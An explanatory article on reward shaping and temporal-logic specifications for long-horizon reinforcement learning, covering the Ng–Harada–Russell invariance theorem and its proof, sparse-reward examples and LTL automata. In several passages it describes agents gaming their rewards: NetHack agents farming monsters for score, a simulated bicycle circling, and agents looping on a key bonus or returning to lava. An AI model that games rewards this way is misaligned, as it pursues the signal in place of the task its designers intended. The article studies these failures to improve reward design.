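# Reward shaping and specification-based rewards for long-horizon reinforcement learning

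## Long tasks, sparse rewards and the two ways to write a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. These agents have beaten the best human players at Go and poker, games whose rules define what counts as winning. For most other tasks, someone has to decide when to give a reward and how large to make it, and the agent gets no other indication of what it is supposed to do.

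Choosing a reward is hardest when the task is long. A warehouse robot may make thousands of small movements before anyone can tell whether the box has arrived. If the only reward comes at that moment, the agent has nothing to learn from until it succeeds by luck. Designers write rewards for such tasks in two main ways. Some add rewards along the way by hand, which is called reward shaping. Others write the task as a logical formula, called a specification, and have a program compute a derived reward from it.

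### The basic terms

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the transition function at first, so it has to act in the real environment or a simulator and observe the results. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state produces a run, a sequence of states and actions. An episode is one complete attempt at the task.

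Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Most work discounts that sum, so the return of a run is G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The horizon H is the number of steps over which the agent collects rewards. Discounting also gives an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, beyond which rewards count for little. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent in a grid gathers 40 items that lie in two clusters. The best γ was 0.938 when the clusters were tight, an effective horizon of about 16 steps, and 0.969 when they were scattered, or about 32 steps. At γ = 0.938, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 0.2 per cent of an immediate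 one, so a long task needs a γ close to 1 for rewards at the end to matter.

A reward is sparse if it is almost always zero, and dense if it gives information at most steps. In *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) measure the share of all possible transitions that give more than the base reward, and call the reward sparse when that share is above zero but far below 1. They set no threshold, so the definition can rank tasks by sparsity but does not classify them as sparse or dense. An agent is more sample-efficient if it needs fewer interactions with the environment to reach a given performance, which matters most when each interaction wears out a physical robot. Reward hacking is gaining high reward through behaviour that the designer did not intend.

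### A key, a door, a goal and some lava

In a simple example, an agent moves around a small grid with two rooms separated by a wall. It must take a key, open the locked door in the wall, and reach a goal square in the other room, and it must never step on lava. The first three requirements must be met in that order because the door will not open without the key. Avoiding lava is a different type of requirement because it must hold at every step of the run, and no single step can fulfil it.

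The key, door and lava come from MiniGrid, a widely used set of test environments. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page describes the version without lava, in which the agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up or toggle the door. The page calls the task difficult for classical algorithms because its reward is sparse. Failure gives a reward of 0. Success gives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), so an agent that reaches the goal halfway through its allowance gets 0.55 and one that reaches it at the last permitted step gets 0.1. The agent gets no reward for picking up the key or opening the door. The reward favors speed, which the task description "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal" doesn't mention. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a related MiniGrid environment in which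 touching lava ends the episode at once.

An untrained agent is unlikely to succeed here. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) points out that the pick-up action has an effect only in the very few states where the agent is correctly positioned in front of the key. The action that opens the door works in just one state, where the agent holds the key and faces the door. The agent learns nothing from trying these actions in any other state.

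### Why length hurts

Suppose that an agent acting at random gets the key in 5 per cent of episodes, opens the door in 5 per cent of the episodes in which it gets the key, and reaches the goal without touching lava in 5 per cent of the episodes in which it opens the door. The probability that it does all three in an episode is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, there is an 88 per cent chance that it will have received no reward after 1,000 episodes. A reward for taking the key would arrive about once every 20 episodes, so the agent would almost certainly receive one within 100 episodes.

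The gap widens with every subgoal. With a fourth subgoal at the same odds, the agent would succeed in 1 episode in 160,000, and with a fifth, 1 in 3.2 million, but it would still earn the reward for the key in 1 episode in 20. If every subgoal is rewarded, and the agent masters each one before it has to find the next, the waits add up instead of multiplying, so finding three subgoals for the first time takes 20 + 20 + 20 episodes on average. That forecast is too optimistic, because real agents need many repetitions to master a step, and they forget. Even so, this shorter wait is the main reason to reward anything before the end.

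Leaving out one intermediate reward slows learning more than one might expect. If the agent is rewarded for the key but not for the door, it must open the door and reach the goal by luck in the same episode, which takes 400 tries on average. *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) considers the general case of a task that only one exact sequence of L actions solves. With |A| actions available at each step, a random episode succeeds with probability |A|⁻ᴸ, so the expected number of episodes before the first success grows exponentially in L. Rewarding landmarks along the way divides the sequence into segments that the agent can solve separately, and leaving out a landmark merges two neighbouring segments into a longer one.

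The standard historical example is the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. To get the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, get down a rope, take a second ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the key as the product of the chances of completing each of these five steps, and report that uniformly random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. They also used a toy cliff walk with N states, where one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it over the edge. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the reward at the end, or about a million when N = 20.

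Salimans and Chen avoided the problem without changing the reward. They recorded one human demonstration, started each episode near its end, and moved the starting point back as the agent improved. In the cliff walk, this reduces the amount of exploration needed to the order of N², or 400 for N = 20. In Montezuma's Revenge, it scored 74,500, a record at the time, after two weeks of training on 128 graphics processors. Weeks later, *Go-Explore* (2019) found ways through the game's first level with an exploration method that used no game-specific knowledge. A better reward is therefore one of several ways to handle long tasks. The demonstration method, however, needs an environment that can be reset to any chosen state, which is not possible with a physical robot.

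Length here means the number of decisions, so a task can get longer without getting more complex. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) made standard robot manipulation tasks ten times longer, partly to model robots whose controllers act more often per second. The problem also arises outside games and robotics. *SAGE* (2026) casts step-by-step reasoning by language models as a finite-horizon MDP with a single reward at the end, where feedback is rare because successful runs are rare.

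More frequent rewards do not always make a task easier. Molinghen and Lenaerts built a small maze with 101 possible transitions, 3 of which reached the goal and gave a reward. They then disabled up to four of the unrewarded transitions. This slightly raised the reward density, the share of transitions that are rewarded, but random exploration reached the exit less often. The change in density is tiny and they chose the maze to make the point, so the result shows only that density can mislead as a measure of difficulty. Their other experiment is more instructive because it kept density constant and varied the delay before the reward. A team of agents had to cross two laser beams to reach the exits, and each agent received a reward for its first crossing of each beam, either immediately or up to four steps late. The agents learned better policies when the reward came sooner.

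Molinghen and Lenaerts use the term "zero-incentive dynamics" for cases where a step required for success earns no reward, such as picking up the key or opening the door in MiniGrid. They tested MASER and HAVEN, two algorithms designed to discover and exploit subgoals. On a harder laser map where crossings earned no reward, neither did better than a standard method without subgoal discovery. On present evidence, someone has to tell the agent that such steps matter.

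### Specifying the task and guiding the agent

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a more frequent reward drew agents away from the task in NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. The aim of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it has nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore commonly used the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. This made rewards frequent, but in a 2021 competition many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over instead of pursuing the amulet.

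*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial on learning from logical formulas, traces this sort of trouble to ordinary reward design, which it argues conflates task specification, or what the agent should accomplish, with the choice of rewards that will guide the agent to learn it effectively. In its example, a robot must carry boxes through a warehouse without collisions. The designer has to decide when to give a reward, how large the collision penalty should be relative to the delivery reward, and how often to give feedback. Each of these choices changes both how quickly the robot learns and which behaviour is optimal.

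Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) argue much the same in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*: in reward shaping, the designer overloads one function with both jobs. They contrast this practice with the advice in Sutton and Barto's standard textbook that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". Few people follow that advice. In Booth and colleagues' survey of 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error, adjusting it until the agent learned.

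*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a three-state example in which rewarding a means as if it were an end produces the worst possible policy. The agent starts in a state that has reward 0 and usually takes a long time to leave. It then passes through an intermediate state with reward −1 and reaches a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the start. The best policy is to keep moving. Suppose the designer tries to encourage progress by giving a reward of M/20 in the intermediate state. The policy that maximises this altered reward stays there forever, because going on to the goal means another long wait at the start. Under the original reward, this policy earns −1 at every step, which is the lowest possible average.

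The example depends on the goal being hard to revisit and the intermediate state being easy to stay in. If either condition is missing, rewarding the intermediate state may do no harm. Some shaping rewards provably leave the best policy unchanged. These rewards equal the discounted change in a potential function, which assigns each state a number chosen by the designer.

A specification separates defining the task from helping the agent learn. Jothimurugan and colleagues write tasks in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "eventually" and "always", so that each run either satisfies the formula or does not. The agent's objective is to maximize the satisfaction probability, the chance that a run of its policy satisfies the formula. For the grid, the formula would cover the key, the door, the goal and the lava, and would contain no numbers to tune. The formula may still fail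 to capture what the designer had in mind, but the designer can judge this without considering what will help the agent learn.

The formula does not provide guidance. For a task with a fixed horizon, the simplest derived reward in the tutorial is 1 after H steps if the run satisfied the formula, and 0 otherwise. In the grid, this is the 1-in-8,000 reward again. Jothimurugan and colleagues note that such sparse rewards can require extensive exploration, especially for complex formulas. They suggest shaping as a remedy, for instance with a reward that rises as the robot nears its target. *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), an earlier paper from the same group, had already used shaping in an algorithm that translates a formula into rewards and then adds a further shaping step to give partial credit for subtasks.

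So the line between shaping a reward by hand and deriving one from a logical specification is not sharp. An agent trained from a specification still learns from a single stream of numbers, and a careless addition to that stream can still pull it away from the task. However, the formula remains available as an independent test of what the agent does. A designer who shapes by hand can also keep a separate measure of success, as Booth and colleagues do in their experiments, but a designer who uses a specification starts with that measure.

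Anyone choosing between a hand-shaped reward and one derived from a formula needs to know three things. The first is how many interactions an agent needs to learn the task under each reward. The second is how sparse each reward remains after the designer has added bonuses or a program has extracted any intermediate signal the formula contains. The third is how agents exploit each reward, collecting it without doing what the designer meant.

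## Hand-designed reward shaping and when it leaves the best policy unchanged

When an agent never finds the task reward, the designer usually adds other rewards. The simplest is a subgoal bonus, a fixed reward for a useful event, such as +1 for taking the key. A distance reward depends on how near the agent is to the goal, or on how much nearer it has just come. Designers also subtract penalties for unwanted behavior, such as collisions, wasted steps or sharp steering. Many reward functions are weighted sums of all these terms. The agent trains on R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward, but the designer still judges the result by R.

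*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two similar-looking kinds of distance reward on a locomotion task. Both use a score Φ(s) for how promising a state s looks, such as minus the distance to the goal. Direct shaping gives the agent the score itself at every step, while potential-based shaping gives it the improvement in the score. Direct shaping therefore rewards the agent repeatedly for staying wherever the score is high. The bonus in Marklund and colleagues' three-state example was a form of direct shaping.

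Penalties often have a different purpose from bonuses. Someone who penalises sharp steering probably wants a smoother ride even if it takes longer, and so wants the penalty to change which policy is best. A bonus for picking up a key, which nobody wants for its own sake, should help the agent learn without changing what it ends up doing. Keeping the best policy unchanged matters for bonuses of this kind.

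### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for heading towards the goal but did not punish it for heading away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected reward on the half of each circle where it headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half, so the algorithm had learned a good way to earn the reward it was given.

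Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem that explains this failure, illustrates the failure with a row of four squares leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step into the goal, which gives +100. If shaping adds 3 for each step to the right, a step right gives +2 and a step left still gives −1, so an agent that moves back and forth gains 1 every two steps. Without discounting, it can collect more this way than any finite reward for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step to the left fixes this, because moving back and forth then loses 2 every two steps, as it did before shaping. Klassen gets the same result by assigning the squares values of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding to each step's reward the value of the square the agent enters minus the value of the square it leaves.

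### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this repair works in general. Take any potential function Φ, and let the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ be

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Then a policy is optimal for R + F if and only if it is optimal for R. This holds even for a poorly chosen potential. Giving the highest potential to the worst corner of the grid may slow the agent down badly, but it will not change which policy is best. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Evan Porteus had established a similar result in 1975 under the name "transformation method".

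The proof needs two definitions. Q∗(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on, and V∗(s) is the largest of these values in s. An optimal policy picks an action with the largest Q∗ in every state. Q∗ satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over possible next states s′:

Q∗(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q∗(s′, a′)],

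where the maximum runs over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Inside the brackets, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again, moving the subtracted copy inside the maximum:

Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q∗(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

Moving Φ(s′) inside the maximum is legitimate because it is the same for every action a′. Now write Q̂(s, a) for Q∗(s, a) − Φ(s). The equation becomes

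Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)],

which is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, that equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the optimal values under shaping. They differ from the original values by Φ(s), which does not depend on the action. The best action in each state therefore stays the best. Without discounting, the argument also needs an end state that every policy eventually reaches.

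Adding up the shaping rewards along a run gives the same result more directly. Each intermediate state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves. After discounting, these cancel, so over N steps only γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(starting state) remains. If the run never ends and the potential is bounded, the first term goes to zero, and the shaping rewards total −Φ(starting state) whatever the agent did. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, develop the comparison with physics that the word "potential" suggests, in which the energy needed to move through a conservative force field depends only on where the path starts and ends.

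Because the shaping rewards add up to the same total for every policy, the theorem also applies to policies that aren't optimal. If one policy is 5 points worse than another under R, it is also 5 points worse under R + F, so a policy that is nearly optimal under shaping is nearly optimal for the task.

### In what sense only potentials are safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If F does not have the potential form, then some transition function and some task reward exist for which no policy that is optimal under shaping is optimal for the task. No other bonus is therefore safe in every environment, but a particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, suppose the agent cannot drop the key, and the quickest way to the key is also the first part of the quickest way to the goal. A flat bonus of 1 for taking the key then leaves the best policy unchanged,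 although no potential produces this bonus when γ is below 1.

The converse that Ng and colleagues proved does not account for what a designer may know about the environment, such as that an agent in a grid cannot jump across the room or walk through walls. Jenner and colleagues considered a designer who knows which transitions are impossible but nothing else about the dynamics. They showed that potential shaping is still the only safe addition under fairly mild conditions on the remaining transitions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises every change of reward that preserves the optimal policies of one given task. That set is wider, but identifying its members requires knowledge of the task that a designer seldom has before training.

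### The key, picked up again and again

The grid with the key shows what the potential form prevents. Suppose that the agent can drop the key as well as take it, that reaching the goal pays 10 and ends the episode, and that γ = 0.99. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each pickup. An agent that takes the key, drops it and takes it again earns 1 every two steps, which is worth

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.

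Reaching the goal is worth at most 10, even from the next square. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay in the first room and keep picking up the key forever.

Making the bonus smaller is of limited help, because discounting also shrinks the value of the goal. If the goal is 40 steps from the key, its 10 points are worth 6.7 at the moment of the first pickup, and the bonus has to stay below about 0.14 for the agent to stop collecting it and go to the goal. At 400 steps, the limit is below 0.004. A repeatable bonus therefore has to be smaller in longer tasks, even though those are where the agent most needs the help.

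If Φ is 1 in states where the agent holds the key and 0 elsewhere, taking the key gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99. Dropping it one step later gives 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.99, so the loop adds nothing to the return. Keeping the key forever also adds nothing, because each later step gives 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the discounted sum of these penalties is −0.99.

Although every policy earns the same total shaping reward, shaping helps because of when that reward arrives. The agent gets 0.99 when it takes the key and gradually loses the same amount afterwards. An algorithm that updates its estimates after every step therefore starts to favour picking up the key long before it has found the door, and corrects the overestimate as it learns what follows.

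Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the theorem rules out raising the total return by looping, but single steps in a loop can still earn large shaping rewards. It is therefore too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that the theorem guarantees loops earn no shaping reward. With negative potentials, even standing still earns a shaping reward. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, an agent that waits 20 squares away receives 0.99 × (−20) + 20 = 0.2 at each step. If it waits forever, these rewards add up to 20 after discounting, the same total it would have collected on any other course.

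### Choosing a potential

The theorem does not specify which potential to use, but its proof suggests V∗. If Φ = V∗, the optimal value under shaping is V∗(s) − V∗(s) = 0 in every state. The best action in each state then has an average shaped reward of zero and every worse action has a negative one, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. In practice V∗ is unknown, but a rough guess may be easy to write down, and by the theorem a wrong guess does not change the best policy.

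Ng and colleagues tried this in a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. Each step gave a reward of −1. A move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. They reasoned that a step aimed at the goal brings the agent roughly 0.8 squares closer, so they used the potential Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal)/0.8, where the distance counts horizontal and vertical steps. They also tested half that potential as a deliberately worse guess.

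Their second grid is closer to a long task. It contains four numbered flags, and the agent has to visit them in order before going to the goal, which makes five subgoals. Let t be an estimate of the number of steps the whole journey takes, and n the number of subgoals the agent has already reached. The potential is

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5.

The formula treats the five legs as equally long and assumes that the agent is, on average, halfway through the current one. If t is 50, the potential starts at −45, rises by 10 at each flag and reaches −5 after the fourth. Without discounting, the shaping reward is therefore 10 at each flag and zero otherwise. This works like ordinary subgoal bonuses, except that if the agent could lose a flag, it would lose the 10 points when it did. Ng and colleagues also tested a finer estimate of the remaining steps. Klassen concludes from these experiments that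 thinking in potentials helps people find useful shaping rewards.

The potential must be a function of the state, but an agent's position in the grid does not show which flags it has visited, so Ng and colleagues added the visited flags to the state. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead lets the potential depend on the whole history of visited states and extends the invariance proof to that case. An automaton built from a specification can also record which flags have been visited, and a program can then compute the potential from that record.

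### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action. After each step it moves the entry towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The table needs some values to start from, often all zeros. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a potential has the same effect as a particular choice of those values.

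He compared two learners that go through the same experiences. One starts from a table Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives the task reward only. Suppose that up to some moment both tables have changed by the same amounts, Δ(s, a). The shaped learner's next correction, before multiplication by α, is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a).

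The unshaped learner's is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a).

Φ(s′) is the same for every a′, so it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), and the two expressions are equal. Both tables start with no changes, so by induction they change identically throughout training. They always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any rule that chooses actions by the differences between their values therefore behaves the same with either table. Such rules include always picking the best action, ε-greedy exploration (picking the best action most of the time and a random one otherwise), and the usual softmax rule.

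For small problems, Wiewiora advised initializing the value table instead of adding a shaping reward. He suggested that shaping might still be useful in continuous state spaces, where there is no table to initialize. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that the equivalence holds for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

The result also explains how a potential that doesn't change the best policy can still make learning very slow. Starting values were already known to matter greatly in tasks where the agent has to reach a goal. If they are too low, the agent keeps choosing the first actions it tries, and the time before it first finds the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they are too high, the estimated value of each action falls when the agent tries it, so the agent moves on to the others and, in a deterministic environment,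 finds the goal in polynomial time. A badly chosen potential can have the same effect as changing the starting values from too high to too low.

### Where an episode ends

Most practical training uses episodes that end, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(final state) does not shrink to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which this term reverses the best choice. From a state with potential 0, the agent can move to either of two end states. One gives no reward and has potential 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has potential 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for moving to the first and 100 + 10γ for moving to the second, so it prefers the one with no reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 990 and about 110.

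Grześ solves this problem by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, whether the agent reached a goal or hit a time limit. If training cuts an episode off after 250 steps, the agent's final state has potential zero for that episode and keeps its usual potential in the others. His earlier proposal, setting the shaping reward of the last step to zero, does not solve the problem because the same imbalance can arise one step earlier.

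The rule has an awkward consequence in the grid with lava. Suppose a designer uses the flags potential for the three subgoals of key, door and goal, with t = 30 and no discounting. The potential is −25 at the start, −15 once the agent has the key and −5 once the door is open. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be zero, and an agent that walks into it without getting the key receives a shaping reward of +25 in one step. An agent that completes the task receives the same total, spread over the three subgoals. The best policy is unchanged, but early in training the shaping reward can encourage an agent that has only ever reached lava to return to it.

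### Potentials that change during training

A designer rarely has a good guess at V∗ before training, but the agent's own estimate improves as it trains. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) uses the agent's current estimate as the potential. This requires changing one line of code in existing algorithms, and it improved sample efficiency on tasks that included Atari games. The original theorem assumes a fixed potential, so it does not cover this method. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the theorem to potentials that vary with time. The shaping reward becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where each state's potential is evaluated at the time the agent arrives there. Each potential is then still added once and subtracted once, so the terms cancel as before.

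That pairing is easy to break when an agent stores past transitions and learns from them repeatedly, as many do. Bahrpeyma notes that if the program recomputes a stored transition's arrival term with a newer potential but leaves the departure term unchanged, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Recomputing both terms with the same current potential is sound at each moment, but the agent's learning target then keeps changing, and the theorem does not cover how well the agent will learn. Bahrpeyma also argues that when the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, invariance holds at best for a much larger process whose states include those estimates, and does not automatically carry over to the original task.

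Potentials that depend on the action can change the optimal policy. The last step of the proof relies on Φ being the same for all actions in a state, and subtracting a different amount from each action can change their order. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 for turning any reward that depends only on the current transition into a potential over states, actions and time. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues showed that this conversion can alter the optimal policy. They proposed instead to add an arbitrary bonus and shrink it to zero by the end of training.

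### Starting values and shifts

Even a fixed potential, correctly set to zero at the end of the episode, can fail in practice. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a Q-learning agent in a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, Φ = V∗. When all Q-values started at −1 or all at 1, the agent did not converge in 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, it learned fast but took a long time to become reliable, because it could not tell untried actions from the best ones. Changing the starting value by 0.01 fixed this.

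This is because, when every Q-table entry starts at the same value Q₀, an action's first update raises its entry only if the shaped reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀, and lowers it if the reward is smaller. Shaping guides early exploration well when the rewards for helpful steps are above this threshold and those for unhelpful steps are below it. A penalty of 1 per step can put the reward for every step below the threshold, even the helpful ones, and the agent then avoids actions it has already tried.

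Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by adding the constant b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the end states. This adds b to the reward of every step that does not end the episode, and it leaves the ranking of those states unchanged. The right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where r is the ordinary reward per step. They tested this in a grid where the potential measured the distance to the goal and only the goal gave a reward. Agents with this b found the optimal policy quickly, while agents with any of the other values tested did not find it in 250,000 steps, even though the potential was a perfect guide in every run.

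The correction causes a problem at the end of an episode. When each step in the grid gave a reward of −1, the right shift worked in some runs, but others did not converge. With γ = 0.95 and a table that starts at zero, b is 1 and the shift lowers every potential by 20. Ending an episode then adds a shaping reward of around 20 wherever it happens, even when the agent runs out of time. The shift cannot change the best policy, but it caused the lava problem again, with some agents repeatedly returning to a square where they had once run out of time.

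For tasks with a goal, Müller and Kudenko derive bounds on the potential that avoid the problem. If the table starts at zero, the potential should lie between the ordinary reward per step and the reward at the goal. In the lava grid with a goal reward of 10 and no cost per step, potentials of 2 at the start, 5 with the key and 8 with the door open would satisfy these bounds. Reaching the goal from the second room then gives a reward of 10 − 8 = 2, and stepping on lava there gives −8.

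They also tested the shift with neural networks in place of tables, on two standard control problems. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and each step gives a reward of −1. Agents solved this task reliably only with b = 0 or b = 1, and did best with b = 1, the best choice according to the theory. In Cart Pole, the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step it keeps a pole upright. Agents with b at or below zero learned faster there than an unshaped agent, and agents with a positive b hardly learned. Both problems are small, but the direction of the effect matches the theory in each.

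Distance potentials can also reward steps away from the goal, and no constant shift fully prevents this. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, γ = 0.99 and the agent is 200 squares away, a step in the wrong direction earns 0.99 × (−201) + 200 = 1.01. A step in the right direction earns 2.99, but an agent that tries the wrong step first is still rewarded for it. This happens anywhere beyond 99 squares, so it mainly affects long tasks. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with a potential that grows exponentially as the agent gets closer to the goal. Combined with the right shift, this makes the smallest correctly rewarded improvement the same everywhere.

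### The flaws that shaping preserves

Bahrpeyma separates two questions about a shaped reward: whether a solution to the shaped task also solves the original one, and whether the shaped task is easier to learn. The theorem of Ng and colleagues covers only the first, so how much shaping speeds up learning has to be measured. The agents that kept running into the time limit were training on a reward whose optimal policy was correct. They would have found that policy eventually with enough random exploration, but training time is limited.

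Potential-based shaping also preserves the best policy when it is one the designer doesn't want. An agent trained on the NetHack score with a well-chosen potential will at best learn to maximise the score, and will have no more incentive to get the amulet than it had without shaping. In the grid, suppose that the only task reward is 10 for reaching the goal, that γ = 0.99, and that a shortcut along the edge of the lava saves ten steps but carries a 5 per cent chance of falling in. The ten extra steps on the longer route multiply the value of the goal by 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, while the risk on the shortcut multiplies it by 0.95. The best policy therefore takes the shortcut, although the designer wanted the agent never to touch lava. No potential can change that, because the theorem guarantees that the shortcut stays optimal. The designer has to change the task reward itself, for example by adding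 a penalty for lava and choosing its size.

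## How a logical specification becomes a reward

A designer who wants an agent never to touch lava can write exactly that in temporal logic, without choosing the size of a penalty. For the grid with the key and the door, the whole task fits on one line:

F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)) ∧ G ¬lava.

A task can be written as a logical formula such as F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)) ∧ G ¬lava, where F means "eventually", G means "always", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". This formula requires that at some step the agent has the key, at that step or a later one the door is open, and at that step or a later one the agent is on the goal square. It also requires that the agent never stands on lava. A program builds an automaton from the formula, runs it alongside the environment, and gives the agent a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts the run.

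### The operators

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 to reason about computer programs. Programs may run forever, so LTL formulas describe infinite runs. Episodes end, and for them researchers mostly use LTLf, which has the same operators but reads them over finite runs. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, defines them over a sequence of labels l₀, l₁, …, l_H, where each label is the set of propositions that are true at that step. At step i:

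- a proposition p holds if p is in lᵢ;
- X φ ("next") holds if step i is not the last one and φ holds at step i + 1;
- F φ holds if φ holds at some step from i to H;
- G φ holds if φ holds at every step from i to H;
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds at some step j from i to H, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0.

The end of a run is a problem mainly for the operator X (next). At the last step, X φ is false whatever φ is, so no finite run can satisfy a task written as G X ¬lava. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also uses a "weak next", which is true at the last step and otherwise means the same as X.

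Their example of "until" is a robot that earns a reward if its patient takes a medicine after lunch, written as F medicine ∧ (¬medicine U lunch). The second half rules out medicine at any step before lunch but allows both at the same step. Nested F operators also allow two events at the same step, and they don't forbid the later event from happening early as well. If the door in the grid could open without the key, an agent might open it, fetch the key and walk through, and the formula would hold as long as the door was still open. Adding ¬door U key would rule that out.

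### The labelling function

A formula contains a proposition such as "key", but the environment's state is a list of objects and positions. The labelling function L is the code that connects them by taking a state and returning the set of propositions that are true in it. In MiniGrid this takes a few lines, because the program can look up what the agent is carrying. Bacchiani points out that a formula can refer to what happens in the environment only through labels, so a mistake in L changes the task even when the formula is right.

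The designer also has to decide what each proposition means. "Key" could be true whenever the agent is holding the key, or only at the step when it picks the key up. The choice makes no difference for the formula above, but only the first meaning works for F(key ∧ goal), which requires the agent to be holding the key when it is at the goal.

### Why the agent needs memory

Suppose an agent in a corridor of three squares, s, m and t, starts at s and has to go to t and then return to s. Jothimurugan and colleagues use a task of this type to show what an ordinary reward function cannot express. On the middle square, m, the right move depends on whether the agent has already been to t, which cannot be determined from its current position.

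Changing the reward values does not fix the problem. For any discounted reward that depends only on the current state and action, at least one optimal policy always takes the same action in the same state. If that policy moves right on m, the agent reaches t but never returns to s, and if it moves left, the agent never reaches t. Every such reward therefore has an optimal policy that fails the task. In temporal logic, the task is written F(t ∧ F s).

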